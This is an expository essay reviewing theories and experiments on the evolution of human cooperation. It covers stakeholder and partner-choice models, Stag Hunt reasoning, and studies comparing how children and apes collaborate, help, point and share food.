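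Suppose a forager's regular partner falls ill and will raise two fewer children without help, so *B* is 2. The forager's stake in the partner, *s*, is 0.3, because a healthy partner means more successful hunts and more food for the forager's own family. Then *s* × *B* is 0.6, so helping benefits the forager overall if the effort lowers the forager's own expected number of children by less than 0.6. If the effort lowers it by 0.4, the forager's net gain is 0.2.

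Hamilton's rule has the same form, with relatedness, *r*, in place of *s*. It would justify a cost of up to 1 to give the same help to a full sibling, and up to 0.25 for a first cousin, so this partner is worth more help than a cousin and less than a sibling. Relatedness is mutual and doesn't change, but Barclay and colleagues point out that a stake can be one-sided, since one person may depend on another who hardly needs them. It can also shrink when someone grows old or is about to leave the group.

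Depending on partners also differs from kinship in how *B* should be counted. A gene for helping siblings can spread through every extra child a sibling has, but a forager gains from a partner's ability to hunt and gets nothing from the partner's children as such. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) makes this point and supports it with experiments that Barclay ran with Pleasant. Participants paid to keep a cooperative partner in the game, but they were not especially willing to pay just to increase that partner's earnings. A forager's stake in a partner therefore depends on the kind of help, and is large for help that gets the partner hunting again but may be zero for a gift that only lets the partner raise another child.

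A stake can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a game in which helping is the best choice. In the earlier example, helping cost 1 and gave the partner 3, so a player with a stake of more than 1/3 does better by helping, no matter what the partner does. Tomasello and colleagues illustrate this with two thieves, one who can only pick locks and one who can only crack safes. If they have no other way to eat, neither gains by betraying the other to the police, because a free thief without a partner would starve.

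In the stakeholder model, the recipient doesn't have to return the favour or even know about it. Barclay compares the recipient to a tree, which grows leaves to catch the light. Anyone who enjoys its shade has an interest in keeping it alive, even though the tree never returns the favour. Similarly, a partner who has recovered goes hunting again because hunting feeds them. In Trivers's reciprocity, someone who has received a favour can gain by not returning it, but a partner who refuses to hunt loses a meal too. The stakeholder model can therefore explain some of the unconditional help that reciprocity doesn't.

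However, it does not stop people from leaving the help to others. Suppose the sick forager has two regular partners, and each has a stake of 0.3. Each gains 0.6 if the other provides the food but only 0.2 if they provide it themselves. Providing it is better than waiting only if the chance that the other will step in is below one in three. Tomasello and colleagues accept that this is a problem and reply that kin selection has the same weakness, since anyone would rather have another relative rescue their brother. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that the stakeholder model is no worse than kin selection on this point.

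It is also hard to tell how large real stakes are. Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues (2018) note in *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* that it is difficult to measure how particular behaviours affect survival and reproduction. They suggest the easier method of asking people how closely they feel their fates are tied to someone else's, but those feelings may be mistaken.

### Needing a partner and being able to replace one

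The hypothesis depends on foragers having a stake in their partners and on partner choice. These partly conflict, because a forager has a large stake in a partner who would be hard to replace, while partner choice requires that people can replace each other.

Barclay models this conflict for partners who trade favours. Suppose each exchange leaves both partners 2 units better off and has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another. They can expect ten exchanges, so the relationship is worth 20 units to each. One partner then faces a 10 percent risk of death or injury, which the other can halve. The table applies Barclay's formulas to this case and shows the most the helper can give up and still benefit overall.

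| | No replacement available | 80 percent chance of an equally good replacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody sees whether the partner helps** | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Everyone sees, and nobody cooperates again with someone who refuses** | 19 | 19.8 |

Being able to find a replacement partner makes unseen help much less worthwhile and visible help slightly more so. In the model, partner choice encourages visible help only if the chance that others will hold refusing to help against someone is greater than the share of the danger that helping removes. Here, helping removes half the danger, so that chance must be above one half.

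Foragers who could not get food alone needed a partner, but not necessarily a particular one. If a camp had many able hunters, each had little reason to save a sick partner unseen, though he had a strong reason to appear helpful when others were watching. This weakens one argument for the hypothesis, Tomasello and colleagues' claim that foragers can't fake being good partners in front of the people they work with. The claim is plausible for skill, but a hunter who throws a spear well may only be pretending to care about the others.

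Studies by Pleasant and Barclay offer some support for the effect of replacements. People were less willing to save their partner when a good alternative was available than when there was none or only a bad one. However, the participants were playing an economic game for money. The model also assumes that all cooperative partners are equally valuable, but someone with an exceptionally good partner would still have a large stake in that partner, even in a big camp.

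Both parts of the hypothesis could hold despite this conflict, but only under some conditions. Early foragers would have needed enough potential partners to avoid the worst ones, but few enough that losing a good one would hurt them. Small, scattered groups might have met both requirements.

People can also choose a partner freely and then make it hard to leave. Aktipis and colleagues describe *osotua* ("umbilical cord"), a system among Maasai herders. Herders choose their *osotua* partners in a process resembling courtship, and must then help each other in times of need without expecting repayment. The joint commitments that Gilbert and Tomasello describe could do the same on a smaller scale, because partners who have promised to finish a hunt together are harder to replace halfway through. If so, commitment would have helped early foragers keep their partners as well as coordinate with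 them.

### Was ancient foraging a Stag Hunt?

Like Hawkes, Gilby doubted that a chimpanzee gives up much by joining a hunt. He proposed replacing the Stag Hunt with a simpler model, by-product mutualism, in which each chimpanzee hunts for itself and happens to improve the others' chances. The chimpanzees can take up different positions around the monkey without sharing a goal.

Tomasello and colleagues replied that the only apparent difference between the two models is that what a hunter gives up is explicit in the Stag Hunt. But this difference matters for their own explanation. If hunters lose almost nothing when a hunt fails, they don't need to make sure they can rely on one another, and selection would not favour joint goals. If the objection applies only to chimpanzees, it does little to weaken the claim about humans, since Tomasello and colleagues also think chimpanzees hunt without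 joint goals. To defend the claim about humans, they have to show that our ancestors came to lose more when they failed.

The hypothesis also says that early humans were running out of food they could get alone, which should have made the decision to hunt together easier. In the Stag Hunt, this means that the hare, which a hunter can catch alone, was losing its value. If a hare is worth only 0.2, a shared stag is worth 3 and a failed hunt is worth nothing, the stag is the better bet whenever the partner's chance of coming is above about 7 percent.

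The reply to Hawkes and Gilby can help here because it allows the loss to be energy or safety instead of other food. If a hungry forager loses 3 through exhaustion or injury when the attempt fails, the partner's chance of coming has to be above about 53 percent, even though the hare is nearly worthless. The best case for joint goals is therefore foraging that was both necessary and dangerous. Driving a leopard from its kill or attacking a large animal at close range might qualify, but gathering honey from a low branch probably would not.

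Hawkes also doubted that early humans foraged in this way. Modern hunters in the dry African tropics often pursue big game alone. People who scavenge after the predators have left usually find only marrow and the contents of the skull, which they can get without a partner. She asked Tomasello and colleagues to specify what their foragers did and what the alternatives were.

They replied that hunting alone became much safer only within about the last 40,000 years, with the spread of projectile weapons such as bows and arrows. For earlier periods, they pointed to the hunting of adult animals from the cattle and deer families, which was well established by the late Pleistocene (which ended about 12,000 years ago) and sometimes happened earlier. They also said that defending a carcass could count as a stag hunt, since the "stag" does not have to be live prey.

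The point about weapons answers the objection from modern hunters, but it also means that modern hunting can't provide much support for the hypothesis. The examples of prey are specific, as Hawkes had asked, but they date from much later than 2 million years ago. Her point about marrow holds unless early scavengers had to fight for their food. Sterelny thinks they did, and that a pack of early humans throwing rocks could have driven a leopard from its kill, because predators can't risk injury. In his view, this brought in a lot of food and took little intelligence, since the group only had to stay close together, make noise and throw hard.

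Sterelny's scenario makes the early part of the story more believable, but it implies that tolerance and joint goals developed separately. If a noisy mob could win a carcass, scavenging would have favoured individuals who could stand side by side and share the meat, even if they had no shared understanding of what they were doing. Joint goals would then have developed only with hunting that needed a plan and different roles, and the evidence for such hunting comes from a much later period.

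Sterelny disagrees mainly about free riding, which he thinks was a problem from the start, partly because a team of exactly the right size is unreliable. Suppose a hunt needs three people to do their jobs, and each succeeds 90 percent of the time. A team of three makes a kill in about 73 percent of hunts. A fourth hunter who can fill any gap raises this to about 95 percent, so it makes sense to bring one. But if one of the four then secretly does nothing, the rate only falls back to 73 percent, and the slacker still gets a share of the meat. Sterelny adds that excluding slackers is risky because it makes enemies, and foraging societies have high rates of violence between individuals.

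Tomasello and colleagues answered that the benefits of cooperation and people's dependence on each other would have made free riding a minor problem at an early stage. This repeats their position without addressing the case of a spare hunter. Their own account of partner choice offers a better answer, because early foragers who could choose their partners could avoid slackers. Sterelny himself thinks sanctions of this sort must have existed close to the beginning. If they did, the hypothesis still holds, but controlling cheats sometimes put early foragers at a disadvantage.

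In *Primate Sociality to Human Cooperation*, Hawkes (2013) is persuaded by the evidence that shared intentionality distinguishes humans from other apes, but is less convinced that foraging explains why it evolved only in humans. Babies try to share attention and feelings with others many years before they can hunt, and she thinks this fits better with an origin in shared child care. Tomasello and colleagues first replied that skills useful to adults often start to develop in childhood. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera later judged this answer inadequate, because these skills appear so long before people need them for foraging.

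## How do children and apes act when a task needs a partner?

Tomasello's theory makes the same prediction about living children and apes whether shared intentionality first evolved for foraging or for child care. When a task needs two, children should see it as something they and their partner are doing together, while apes should see the partner as a means to their own ends, which psychologists call using the partner as a "social tool". This is hard to test because the two attitudes often lead to the same behaviour. Someone who only wants a partner's help to get a toy will also wait for the partner, pull when he pulls and nudge him if he stops.

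### When the partner stops

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, tested 16 children aged 18 months and 16 aged 24 months, each with an adult partner. They used four devices that each needed two people. Two of the devices held a toy. To get it from the first, one person had to push a cylinder up from below and hold it there while the other reached in. To get it from the second, both had to pull on opposite ends of a long tube. The other two devices were games without a prize. In one, a player slid a wooden block down one of two sloping tubes and their partner caught it in a tin can. In the other, both players held the rim of a small trampoline and bounced the block on it.

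Once a child had managed a task, the adult interrupted the next two rounds. For 15 seconds he looked at the child but did not react. All 32 children communicated with him at least once during these breaks, for example by pointing at the cylinder, pushing the tube towards him or telling him to lift it. On average, they did so in 60 percent of the breaks at 18 months and 64 percent at 24 months. The older children coordinated better with the adult and talked more.

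The researchers gave similar tasks to three young chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo, two aged 51 months and one aged 33 months. Humans had raised all three, and their partner was a caretaker they saw every day. The chimpanzees did quite well when the prize was food. All three took it when the caretaker lifted a door for them, and two lifted the door for her. But none would play on the trampoline, and when the caretaker stopped taking part, as she did 22 times, none made any recognisable attempt to bring her back. The researchers couldn't reliably tell where the chimpanzees were looking, so they may have missed some meaningful glances.

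The table shows what each group mainly did during the breaks, averaged over individuals.

| Main behaviour during the break | Children, 18 months | Children, 24 months | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, or played with the device in some other way | 23% | 17% | 33% |
| Tried to manage alone | 29% | 22% | 54% |
| Waited in position | 26% | 22% | 13% |
| Tried to bring the partner back | 22% | 38% | 0% |

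The difference is less clear-cut than "every child and no chimpanzee" suggests, because the younger children were at least as likely to try to manage alone as to try to bring the adult back. The children also had a partner who knew exactly what to do. In earlier experiments by Brownell and Carriger that paired toddlers with each other, children under 30 months almost never gestured or gave a command when their joint activity broke down.

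Warneken and colleagues admit that they can't fully rule out the social-tool explanation, which is that the children were just trying to get a useful adult working again. But they argue that the children wanted more than the toy, because 30 of the 32 tried at least once to put a toy back after getting it out. This shows that the children enjoyed the activity, but a child who enjoys a swing also wants the pushing to continue and may not care much who pushes.

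The researchers also point out that the same chimpanzees, in other studies, handed people containers the animals couldn't open. So the chimpanzees knew how to use a human as a tool but didn't do it here. The researchers' explanation, that the chimpanzees lacked a joint goal, is therefore incomplete, because an animal that treats people as tools should have prodded the caretaker even without one.

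*Collaborative partner or social tool?* (2012) describes a more direct test. Children aged 21 and 27 months played games in which they either did or did not physically need the adult to reach a concrete goal. A child who sees the adult only as a tool has no reason to coax him back when she can reach the goal without him. The researchers presented their findings as new evidence that children this young understand joint intentions. But a child might also coax back an adult she doesn't need because she enjoys his company.

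The contrast with apes has also weakened. In *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* (Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues, 2025), people played tug-of-war with 23 bonobos and chimpanzees, using a garden hose. The adult apes had to hold back their strength, or they would have pulled the hose into the cage and ended the game. After some pulling back and forth, the human let go and stood still, facing either toward the ape or away. The researchers recorded whether the ape gestured or called, or did something with the hose that could restart the game, such as handing it back. They analysed the first 30 seconds of each break for bonobos and the first 15 for chimpanzees.

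| | Tried to restart the game on the first trial | Tried to restart it, all trials | Median delay before trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Infant bonobos (2.5 to 4.5 years)** | 0 of 5 animals | 10 of 29 trials | 10.3 seconds |
| **Older bonobos (6 to 30 years)** | 9 of 13 animals | 29 of 52 trials | 9.1 seconds |
| **Adult chimpanzees (9 to 23 years)** | 3 of 5 animals | 43 of 58 trials | 4.5 seconds |

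If the researchers read these actions correctly, apes sometimes try to restart a game with a human partner. The adult chimpanzees tried in 74 percent of the breaks, more often than the toddlers in the 2006 study communicated. The figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because even dropping the hose outside the cage counted as an attempt.

The results also suggest that the three chimpanzees in the 2006 study may have been too young to try to bring their partner back. The infant bonobos were about the same age, and they tried less often than the older bonobos when the human was facing them. A quarter of their attempts began more than 17 seconds after the game stopped, whereas the breaks in the 2006 study lasted only 15 seconds. There is still an age difference between children and apes, since children try to bring a partner back at 18 months, in games they have just learned. The infant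 bonobos mostly just touched the human, who was usually the woman looking after them, and Heesen and colleagues think they may have been afraid that she was abandoning them.

None of this shows that the adult apes had a joint goal. Heesen and colleagues note that an ape may enjoy tug-of-war and know that it needs a human partner, without any sense of commitment. They also had no comparison in which a person stood still without having played first, so some of the gestures may have been ordinary bids for attention. The 2006 study of toddlers lacked this comparison too. Another study found that dogs also try to bring a partner back. If trying to restart a game isn't enough to show a joint goal in an adult chimpanzee, it isn't enough in a toddler, and Tomasello needs better evidence both that toddlers have joint goals and that apes don't.

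### What an agreement changes

*Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments* (Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues, 2009) tested how children react when an adult stops playing with them. The adult either agreed with the child to play a game together or joined the child's own game uninvited, and later stopped playing. The 24 three-year-olds tried to bring her back, or waited for her, significantly more often if they had agreed to play together. The 24 two-year-olds showed no such difference. Since the children lost the same playmate either way, enjoying her company does not explain why the three-year-olds responded differently after an agreement.

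An agreement also affects how children leave. When three-year-olds take leave of an adult they have agreed to play with, Tomasello and colleagues interpret this as asking to be excused. Children who have only been playing alongside someone don't seem to think they owe that person such a request. In *Three-year-olds' understanding of the consequences of joint commitments*, Graefenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello had three-year-olds either agree to assemble a puzzle with a puppet or work on one puzzle while the puppet worked on another. Those who had agreed to work together were more likely to wait for the puppet when they went to fetch something, and more likely to help it without prompting.

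A harder test of commitment is whether someone keeps working after getting what they wanted. Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Children's developing commitments to joint goals*, paired 48 children aged two and a half or three and a half on a device that gave one child her reward early. The other child could get hers only if the first kept working for no further reward. The older children did this eagerly, but less eagerly when they had not been collaborating. The younger children did not help in the same way, although a second study confirmed that children their age understood how the device worked.

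Greenberg, Hamann and colleagues (2010), in *Chimpanzee helping in collaborative and noncollaborative contexts*, gave chimpanzees a comparable choice. In a pulling task, one animal already had its reward and its partner still needed help. Sometimes the first animal had received its reward for free, and sometimes the two had already begun working together. The chimpanzees often helped, even when the partner did nothing to ask for it, but they were no more willing to help a partner they had been working with. Tomasello and colleagues cite this study when they write that chimpanzees, unlike children, don't keep pursuing a joint goal until both partners have their reward. That wording overstates the contrast, because the chimpanzees often helped their partners get food. The difference is that collaboration made the older children more willing to help but had no such effect on the chimpanzees.

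Simpler explanations could also fit these results. An agreement tells a child what the adult is going to do, so a child may react to the break mainly because it is unexpected. Adults also teach children to say goodbye, wait for others and finish what they start, and children have had many more of these lessons by three and a half than by two and a half. The ages also fit Tomasello's account, since he thinks commitment develops later than joint goals. To test whether commitment matters beyond predictability, researchers could compare an adult who has agreed to play with one who has been just as predictable but has made no agreement.

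### Taking over the partner's part

People who share a goal should also know something about each other's part in reaching it. Tomasello and Carpenter tested this in 2005 by having partners swap roles. Tomasello and colleagues report that young children knew what to do in the new role from watching their partner, while chimpanzees seemingly did not. The researchers suggest that humans picture a joint activity from a bird's-eye view, as a set of roles that anyone could fill. The chimpanzees were the same three that Warneken and colleagues tested, so much of the evidence for this difference between the species comes from only three animals.

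The toddlers in the 2006 study also swapped roles between their first and second sessions of the cylinder task and the game with two tubes. They coordinated no better in the second session, so playing one role did not noticeably help them with the other. This is weak evidence against Tomasello's view, because adults had already demonstrated both roles and the toddlers may have had little left to learn by swapping.

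Warren, McEwen and Call (2025), in *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?*, tested ten chimpanzees (nine adults and a five-year-old) at Edinburgh Zoo. Each chimpanzee sat in front of a small see-saw with a grape at one end. When the see-saw tipped, the grape rolled onto a strip of paper that the chimpanzee could pull in. An experimenter tipped the see-saw by hand for the first group of five, and a falling lever tipped it for the second. After 100 rounds, the experimenter and the lever stopped tipping the see-saw, but the chimpanzees could now reach it themselves. If the first group had kept track of what the experimenter did, they should have found it easier than the second group to start tipping the see-saw themselves.

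They were no more successful overall, as three of the five animals in each group got a grape at least once in twelve attempts. However, two of the chimpanzees who had worked with the experimenter pressed the see-saw down by hand, as she had done, and each did so six times. The other four successful animals used the strip of paper as a lever or poked at the see-saw with a stick.

Warren and colleagues found that this difference in method was statistically significant, but they counted every success, and all the successes by hand came from only two animals. If the training made no difference and two of the ten chimpanzees were simply more inclined to use their hands, dividing the animals at random would have put both in the experimenter's group about 22 percent of the time.

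Warren and colleagues are cautious for similar reasons, and add that the experimenter's hand may have drawn attention to the right spot. They also had no group that watched someone tip the see-saw without depending on that person for food, so they can't tell whether learning from a partner differs from ordinary learning by watching. An earlier study by Fletcher, Warneken and Tomasello was also inconclusive. Chimpanzees learned a role 50 percent faster if they had already played the opposite one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

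Human adults seem to take in a partner's goal even when their own task does not require it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Yours Is Mine*, seated 15 pairs of strangers side by side at a screen and had them search arrays of small pictures without communicating. One person looked for animals and the other for plants, and a round succeeded only if both answered correctly. Afterwards they took a surprise memory test in separate rooms. They recognised pictures from their partner's category better than other pictures that had appeared just as often, such as clothes and furniture. A second experiment found the same effect with inanimate objects as targets. In a third, the memory advantage lasted three days, and participants searched more efficiently after switching categories with their partner.

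All the pairs in the first experiment had to succeed together, so the result doesn't show that cooperation caused the better memory. Li and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which two people sat side by side but searched separately, and each still remembered more pictures from the other's category than from an unrelated one. Knowing what someone nearby is looking for may therefore be enough to improve memory. In the third experiment, some of the improvement in searching could also have come from practice.

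Keeping track of a partner's task may not be uniquely human either. Warren and colleagues discuss experiments in which monkeys of several species did worse at a task because they responded to a cue intended for their partner. The experimenters took this as a sign that the monkeys represented the partner's task as well as their own. But both monkeys got a reward when either one responded correctly, so each could have learned to associate the partner's cue with food.

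### Going for the stag, or working alone

Tomasello and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Anke Bullinger and colleagues adapted the Stag Hunt for pairs of chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee had a food it liked less, the "hare", which it would lose for good if it left. Then a better food appeared, the "stag", which the two could get only by working together. When a partner was present, the chimpanzees left for the stag about 90 percent of the time, without first communicating or checking what the partner was doing. They did the same when a barrier hid the partner, although they could have looked around it. A chimpanzee that reached the stag first sometimes banged on things, apparently to get the other to come, but by then it had given up its hare.

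The chimpanzees had little reason to communicate, so their silence doesn't show that they were unable to plan together. If a shared stag is worth 3 and a hare is worth 1, as before, and the partner comes 90 percent of the time, going straight for the stag earns 2.7 on average. An animal that could find out for certain whether its partner was coming, and kept its hare when the partner was not, would earn 2.8. The gain of 0.1 is so small that a human might not bother to ask either.

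Experiments in which chimpanzees lose more by staying silent are therefore more informative. Warren and colleagues report that in Stag Hunts, chimpanzees coordinate best when they can easily see what their partner chooses, so that one can lead and the other follow. When they would have to communicate to get started, they tend not to collaborate at all. This finding is better evidence of a limit on how chimpanzees coordinate with each other.

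What chimpanzees expect from a partner may limit them more than their ability to communicate. In Hirata and Fuwa's experiment, chimpanzees did not ask other chimpanzees for help with a joint task, but they did ask humans once they had learned that they couldn't do it alone. In the see-saw experiment, all the chimpanzees communicated with the experimenter when the see-saw stopped working, whether a person or a lever had tipped it before. They did so about 30 percent more after they had wrongly pulled out the paper and could do nothing more by themselves. Chimpanzees may ask for help only when they have nothing left to try and expect the other to help. This could also help explain why the three young chimpanzees in 2006 did not communicate and mainly tried to manage alone in 11 of the 22 breaks.

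Chimpanzees seem to prefer working alone. When researchers let them choose between getting food alone or with a partner, they mostly chose to get it alone, while children mostly chose to collaborate. Tomasello and colleagues draw this comparison from two studies, one by Rekers, Haun and Tomasello and the other by Bullinger, Melis and Tomasello (2011), *Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, prefer individual over collaborative strategies towards goals*.

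The preference shows that children find working together more attractive, but not that they think about it differently. A chimpanzee that has often lost food to stronger animals has good reason to avoid company at meals, even if it could form a joint goal. Children may join in because it is fun and because adults encourage it. Chimpanzees also change their behaviour when they can't manage alone. In an experiment by Melis, Hare and Tomasello, a chimpanzee that could pull in a board of food by itself did so and left its partner behind a door. When the board needed two animals, it waited for the partner or opened the door to let it in. The chimpanzee evidently understood that it needed the other animal, but it would also have to understand this if it were using its partner as a social tool.

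## When do children and apes help and share?

A chimpanzee that opens a door because it needs a partner is acting in its own interest. To find out whether apes and children also help when they gain nothing, researchers test three kinds of generosity: doing something for someone, giving them information, and giving them food. Researchers often call all three altruism, but they mean only that the helper gets no immediate reward. They don't measure any effect on reproduction.

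### Picking up what someone has dropped

In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) showed 24 infants aged 18 months a man who had problems such as dropping a marker he couldn't reach, or bumping into closed cabinet doors with his arms full of magazines. Each of the ten situations had a control version without a problem. In one, for example, he threw the marker down on purpose. Each infant saw five situations with a problem and five without. In six of the ten situations, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when there was a problem, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once, without reward or praise. In 84 percent of the cases where they helped, they did so within ten seconds, before the man had looked at them or said anything.

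The researchers also tested three young chimpanzees with their caretaker. Their ages suggest they were the same three that had refused to play on the trampoline. When the caretaker was reaching for something, they handed it to her in 24 of 39 trials, compared with 3 of 39 when she showed no need for it. They did not reliably help with any other kind of problem. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes it easy to see what someone wants, so in the other situations the chimpanzees may have been willing to help but not understood how.

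Those chimpanzees knew the caretaker well, so Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, tested 36 wild-born chimpanzees with a human they hardly knew, as well as 36 infants aged 18 months. The person either reached for an object or only looked at it, and either offered a reward for it or did not. Both species handed it over more often when the person reached, and the reward made no difference. Among those who saw the person reach, 12 of 18 chimpanzees and 16 of 18 infants helped at least once. The infants needed less prompting, giving 77 percent of their help before the person called them by name, compared with 47 percent for the chimpanzees.

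The researchers then made helping harder by placing the stick 2.5 metres up for the chimpanzees and putting obstacles in the infants' way. The chimpanzees and infants who had helped before kept helping, but now they helped just as often when the person wasn't reaching. The researchers think these helpers had learned earlier that the person wanted the object. They may also have got used to fetching it.

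A third experiment is harder to explain by habit. One chimpanzee wanted to enter a room with food, but a chain held the door shut and only a second chimpanzee could release it. The nine chimpanzees in the second role released the chain in 67 percent of their first two trials and 89 percent of their last two. When the food was behind a different door, so releasing the chain was useless, the rate fell from 56 percent in the first two trials to 39 percent in the last two. The overall difference was significant on a one-sided test but would narrowly have missed the usual threshold on a two-sided one. The growing gap is stronger evidence that the helpers came to see when their help was needed. The helpers didn't beg for any of the food afterwards.

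Chimpanzees also give each other tools. In *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009) put pairs of chimpanzees in neighbouring booths and gave each one the tool its partner needed. The chimpanzees passed the tools across when their partner asked. Together with the door experiment, this makes it hard to argue that only humans help without a reward.

### Is toddlers' helpfulness natural?

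Later studies confirm that toddlers help, although less reliably than "22 of 24" might suggest. In a larger sample described in *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood*, about 53 percent of 18-month-olds returned a dropped pen. These children had only one chance, and the experimenter never looked at them. That rate is compatible with the earlier result, because a child with a 53 percent chance of helping on each of five occasions would help at least once 98 percent of the time. In *Better Language — Faster Helper*, 89 of 100 toddlers picked up a dropped spoon. The 11 who didn't were about six months younger on average and had weaker language for their age.

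Rewarding toddlers for helping can make them less willing to help later, which suggests that they don't help only for what they can get. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, Warneken and Tomasello studied 36 German children. Each child first picked up dropped objects for a woman five times. Each time, she gave 12 of the children a toy cube they could use to work a jingling machine, thanked and praised another 12, and did not respond to the rest. After that she gave no rewards or praise, and the children had to leave an attractive musical toy to help her. The children who had received cubes helped in 53 percent of trials, compared with 81 percent for those she had praised and 89 percent for those she had ignored.

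This is good evidence that toddlers don't need material rewards to help, but it doesn't show that they care about the person they are helping. Psychologists had already found the same effect in three- to five-year-olds, who drew less after drawing for a prize. Children draw because they enjoy it, and toddlers may fetch things for the same reason. The result also applies only to keen helpers, since the researchers left out 18 children who didn't help often enough in the first part, including some who would not leave their parent.

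Adults may also have taught these children to help. *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds* (Aime, Broesch and colleagues, 2017) describes research by Dahl and colleagues in which young children helped more during and after encouragement from an adult. If teaching fully explained helping, helping should vary with how adults raise children. It does vary somewhat, but Western children don't consistently help more or less than others. In one study, two-year-olds in Canada helped more than those in Peru and India, while in another, toddlers in India helped more than German ones.

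Aime and colleagues tested 19 children aged two to five in villages on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu where people grow their own food and have no electricity. In one test, the experimenter dropped something without noticing, so she gave no sign that she needed help. The children helped more often when she had shown earlier that she wanted the object. This suggests they understood what she wanted without her asking for help, though the sample was small and some of the children were old enough to have done plenty of chores.

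Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*, tested 336 children aged four to nine in Germany, Namibia, Kenya, Bolivia and Argentina. Each child watched another child of the same age who either couldn't open a box or had spilled marbles. The estimated chance of helping with the box ranged from 75 percent among Kikuyu children in Kenya to 88 percent among Quechua children in Bolivia. For the marbles, which the other child could easily pick up alone, it ranged from 45 to 76 percent. Older children helped less with the marbles than younger children did, but about as much with the box.

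German children were more than three times as likely as those in any other group to explain how the box worked while also opening it, perhaps because German parents explain more. The study shows that children in very different societies help each other, and that they increasingly do so where help is needed. It can't show where the wish to help comes from, because by age four, children everywhere have had years of teaching.

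### Pointing for someone who doesn't know

Pointing something out takes almost no effort and gives no food away, so an animal that wants to help has little reason not to do it. Pointing also matters to Tomasello's theory because foragers who depend on each other benefit when a partner knows where the prey went. To inform a partner, an individual has to notice what the partner doesn't know and want to share it. Tomasello (2006) argued that psychologists should explain why humans point as well as why apes don't, since not pointing is normal for animals.

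Infants start pointing to inform others at about their first birthday. In *Twelve-month-olds communicate helpfully and appropriately for knowledgeable and ignorant partners*, Liszkowski, Carpenter and Tomasello (2008) had a woman use two dull office objects, which then slid to the floor on either side of her, though she saw only one of them fall. She then looked around and asked where "it" was. In 37 percent of trials, the 28 infants pointed first to the object she hadn't seen fall, and in 26 percent they pointed first to the other one. This difference was small, statistically significant only in a one-sided test, and due entirely to the object that fell second. A second experiment used a single object, and infants again pointed more often when the woman hadn't seen it fall. They never got to play with the object, so they weren't pointing to ask for it.

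Apes point mainly to get things for themselves. *Different social motives in the gestural communication of chimpanzees and human children* (Bullinger, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2011) tested whether chimpanzees and 25-month-olds would point to show an adult where a tool was hidden. The adult would use the tool to get a reward, either for the one who pointed or for herself. The children pointed reliably in both cases, but the chimpanzees pointed reliably only when they would get the reward.

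Selfishness can't fully explain this apparent difference in motive. According to *Thirty years of great ape gestures*, apes don't inform a partner even when they are working together and the information would help them get what they want. A selfish ape should point in that situation. Apes therefore seem to have some difficulty with the act of informing, perhaps because they think of pointing as a way to ask for things rather than to share information.

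An experiment with bonobos suggests that they can take account of what a partner doesn't know. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested three males, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco. While a bonobo watched, one experimenter hid food under one of three cups. A second experimenter either saw this through a window or had his view blocked. After ten seconds, the second experimenter chose a cup, and the bonobo got the food if he chose correctly. The bonobos pointed more often and more quickly when he hadn't seen where the food was. The primatologist Catherine Crockford, who was not involved in the study, told Michigan Public (2025) that the effect appeared in at least two of the three animals.

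Tibor Tauzin proposes a simpler explanation in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (2025). During training, the bonobos had learned that an experimenter who watched the hiding would give them the food anyway, so they didn't need to point. When his view was blocked, a bonobo that didn't point got the food only a third of the time. The bonobos could therefore have learned when pointing would help them get food without thinking about what the experimenter knew. Townrow and Krupenye report no sign that the bonobos learned during the test, but the bonobos may have learned from dealing with people beforehand. In *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), an answer to two other critics, Townrow and Krupenye accept that the bonobos may have pointed because they weren't sure the experimenter would find the food, without understanding that he didn't know where it was.

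Even if Townrow and Krupenye are right about what the bonobos understood, their experiment doesn't show that the bonobos wanted to help, since the bonobos got the food themselves. A better test of motive would combine it with the experiment by Bullinger and colleagues, so that the human sometimes knew where the food was and sometimes didn't, but always ate it. An ape that pointed more often when the human didn't know would then be helping without gaining anything itself.

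Upbringing may also affect how apes point. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* lists many cases in which apes, including Kanzi and Nyota, pointed to inform or to share interest. Most of these apes grew up in human homes or had language training. Some of the cases involving other apes are answers to questions such as "Where is your nose?", which show that an ape can point to inform but not that it is trying to help. Townrow and Krupenye describe a study by Crockford and colleagues in which wild chimpanzees gave more warning calls about a snake when other group members hadn't seen it. They caution that the callers may have been responding to the others' behaviour or to their own alarm. A caller may also benefit from keeping its group alive.

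### Food for a companion

Chimpanzees seem much less generous with food. Tomasello and colleagues describe experiments by Joan Silk and colleagues in 2005 and Keith Jensen and colleagues in 2006, in which chimpanzees pulled in food for themselves and could choose whether a companion got some too. The chimpanzees were indifferent to whether their companion got food. In a similar test by Brownell and colleagues, two-year-old children more often chose the option that also fed their companion.

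Warneken and colleagues objected in 2007 that the chimpanzees in these experiments were busy getting their own food and that their companions did nothing to show they needed help. Later studies that used other methods found chimpanzees to be more generous. *Why help others?* describes tests in which chimpanzees could exchange one kind of token for food for themselves, or another kind for food for both themselves and a companion. Most chose the tokens that fed both. Another experiment found that chimpanzees preferred to deliver food to friends.

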